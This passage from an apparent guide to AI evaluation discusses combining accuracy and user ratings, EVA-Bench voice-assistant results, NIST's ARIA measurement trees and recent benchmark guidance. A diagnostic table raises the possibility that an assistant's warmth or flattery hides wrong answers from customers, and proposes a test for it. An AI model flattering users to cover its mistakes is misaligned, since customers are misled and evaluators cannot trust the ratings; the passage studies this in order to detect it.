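### Minimum thresholds and separate scores

Another rule is to set a minimum for accuracy and then choose the highest-rated version among those that pass. Here is what each rule would do:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, accuracy scaled from 0% to 100% | B |
| Equal weights, accuracy scaled from 80% to 100% | A |
| Equal weights, z-scores of the two versions | Tie |
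| Accuracy of at least 90%, then the higher rating | A |
| Accuracy of at least 85%, then the higher rating | B |
| Separate scores | No automatic winner |

The choice of threshold also determines which service wins, but the bank can justify a threshold by the harm that mistakes cause. It can set a separate threshold for each kind of mistake and allow far fewer leaks of customer data than clumsy explanations.

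*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds to score voice assistants for airlines, human resources and IT support. A conversation passes on accuracy only if the assistant completes the task, follows the company's policies closely enough and pronounces details such as confirmation codes correctly. The researchers chose thresholds because an average can hide a serious failure. An assistant that failed the task but did the rest perfectly would still average 0.67. A conversation passes on experience if the assistant speaks at the right moments, makes progress and is brief enough.

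The study reports pass rates for accuracy and experience separately. None of the 12 systems had pass rates above 50% for both. The most accurate system passed 50.4% of conversations on accuracy but only 0.7% on experience. Another passed 20.5% on accuracy and 27.3% on experience. Their averages are 26% and 24%, so a composite index that averaged the two rates would make two very different products look almost the same.

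Keeping the scores separate also helped show why the systems differed. Among systems that convert speech to text before a language model answers, the three most accurate took more than 5 seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool. The two with the best experience scores took less than 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. A company could therefore look for a faster model of similar quality, an option it would not have seen from the average alone. However, the experience scores come from LLM judges and timing rules, so callers might not agree with them.

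A buyer can also use separate scores to shorten a list of candidates without assigning weights to the measures. Eight of the 12 systems did worse than some other system on both measures, so a buyer who cares only about these measures could drop them. The remaining four form the *Pareto frontier*, where switching to a system that scores higher on one measure means accepting a lower score on the other. Choosing among those four still requires deciding which measure matters more.

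A weighted sum is the best choice when a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on the other and the bank has to compare many versions quickly, such as when it tests dozens of wordings for its instructions to the assistant. It is a bad choice when it would let customers' liking for the assistant offset wrong fees or leaked data.

Thresholds suit those cases, but they can let a small difference in accuracy outweigh a large difference in rating. With a minimum of 90%, a version with 89.9% accuracy and a rating of 4.9 loses to one with 90.0% and a rating of 3.0. A version can also fail by chance. If its true accuracy is 91% and the bank grades 500 conversations without error, the measured accuracy will fall below 90% about 22% of the time. A cautious bank can require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed the minimum. Version A, at 92%, would then fail with 500 conversations, where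 the interval starts at 89.6%, but pass with 1,000, where it starts at 90.3%.

Separate scores are best for readers with different needs, such as the buyers of a published comparison, but inside a company they can leave the decision to whoever argues most forcefully for a favourite version. The bank should therefore agree on its thresholds and exchange rate before it sees the results.

### Three levels of testing in NIST's ARIA programme

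The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several kinds of evidence without losing the detail. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to summarise television series without spoilers, plan meals and plan trips. The programme tests applications at three levels:

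- *Model testing* uses a fixed set of prompts.
- *Red teaming* has people try to make the application break its rules.
- *Field testing* has people use the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal around their own diet.

Trained annotators judge the conversations from all three levels, and the red teamers and field testers fill in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combines the answers in a *measurement tree*. Each answer becomes a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The tree summarises these scores by question, then by source (annotators or users), then by level of testing, mostly with averages. The score at the top of the tree is the worst of the three levels' scores.

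For a meal planner, the risk scores were 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The overall risk is the highest of these, 6.30, whereas an average would have been 4.16. Like a threshold, the maximum prevents good results in one test from hiding bad ones in another. But it also lets one unreliable test decide the result, and the meal planner's high score came from a small sample. Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking models by these scores until they can measure the uncertainty. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for certification, so a company cannot treat a good result as official approval.

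### What to do when the two kinds of evidence disagree

Before looking for an explanation, the bank should check that both scores cover the same version and period, and that the disagreement is larger than the margins of error. It should then collect both scores for the same conversations. If accuracy on real conversations differs from accuracy on the benchmark, the test cases are at least part of the problem. If the two scores still disagree on the same conversations, the scoring rule differs from how customers judge the answers.

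The ARIA pilot allows a rough version of this check. The meal planner did badly in model testing, but its field testers liked it. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators saw, the model struggles with single automated prompts, or the prompts do not resemble normal use. An application that summarised television series showed the opposite pattern.

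NIST (2025) published the scores for each question, and annotators answered five of the questions in both model testing and field testing. The middle row below averages the field-testing scores for those five questions.

| Risk score (higher is worse) | Meal planner | Television summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, fixed prompts | 6.30 | 2.29 |
| Annotators, field-test conversations | 2.84 | 2.88 |
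| Users, field-test conversations | 2.03 | 5.00 |

Most of the meal planner's gap appears between the first two rows, where the same kind of people judged different conversations. Users missing problems can therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The fixed prompts were also rather unusual. One asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

For the television summaries, annotators gave similar scores in both settings, but users' ratings differed from theirs. In questionnaires, users reported no spoilers and found the information fairly accurate, but gave it only middling scores for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. The application may have avoided spoilers by withholding too much, which could explain the gap. The pilot had only 19 field testers, so these results are tentative and need follow-up.

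When a service has a high score but a low rating, the bank can separate the likely causes as follows:

| Likely cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is easier than customers' real questions | Score a random sample of real conversations by the same rule | Accuracy is much lower than on the benchmark |
| Correct replies are too long, cold or slow | Randomly vary the length, tone or delay but keep the facts the same | Ratings rise with a different style or a faster reply |
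| Customers dislike the bank's policy | Have employees announce the same decisions | The employees get low ratings too |
| Customers cannot act on a correct reply | Check their accounts a few days later | Many customers have not completed the task |
| Mainly unhappy customers leave ratings | Ask a random sample of customers and follow up with those who do not answer | The average rating is higher |

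A low score with a high rating has different causes:

| Likely cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers do not notice mistakes | Specialists review well-rated conversations that failed, and the bank gives customers the right answer and asks them to rate again | Specialists confirm the mistakes, and ratings fall |
| The mistakes hardly matter to customers | The same review and second rating | Specialists confirm the mistakes, but ratings stay high |
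| The scoring rule rejects good answers | The same specialist review | Specialists accept many of the answers |
| The benchmark is harder than customers' real questions | Score a random sample of real conversations by the same rule | Accuracy is higher than on the benchmark |
| Warmth or flattery makes up for mistakes | Randomly vary the tone but keep the facts the same | Ratings of wrong answers fall when the tone is neutral |

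Several causes can be present at once, so the bank needs to count cases. Suppose it scores 200 of version B's conversations and finds 28 failures, 20 of which have a rating of 4 or 5. Specialists review those 20 and decide that 8 replies were acceptable and 12 were wrong. If the 8 failures they did not review are real, the version's accuracy in this sample rises from 86% to 90% (180/200). The bank should correct the scoring rule and apply it to version A as well, since A may also have lost points unfairly. It should also have specialists review some conversations that passed, because a rule can accept wrong answers.

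The 12 wrong but well-rated replies need a different response. If the assistant quoted an old fee, the bank should put accuracy ahead of the customer's high rating. If the assistant only called a "current account" a "checking account", the bank can reasonably let the rating decide. Specialists should therefore record whether each reply contains a mistake and how serious it is.

### Official guidance since the pilot

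In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing automated benchmarks for a stated objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks especially when time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

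Researchers at Princeton argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that benchmarks should measure more than accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 runs and found that consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failures had improved much less than accuracy. They want evaluators to repeat each task, vary its wording and record how serious the failures are. Two assistants that are both right 90% of the time can differ greatly if one always fails on the same kind of request and the other fails unpredictably. A bank could have an employee handle the kind of request the first assistant fails on, but it would not know which of the second assistant's requests to redirect.

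They also point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant that helps a person but too low for one that acts alone. If a bank employee reviews every reply and catches 80% of the mistakes, a 10% error rate falls to 2% in the replies customers receive. If the assistant answers customers directly, the rate stays at 10%.

International guidance is similarly limited in scope. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red teaming, the special problems of testing agents, or the interpretation of results. A company that follows it may get more reliable scores but still has to decide how to weigh them.

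NIST has started to address the other kinds of evidence. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after launch and found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft method for combining several tests into an assessment. An organisation starts from its own objectives, then chooses "events" and tools that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. For the bank, the events could be a benchmark of past disputes, a red-teaming session on customer privacy and a field test in which customers try to dispute a payment.
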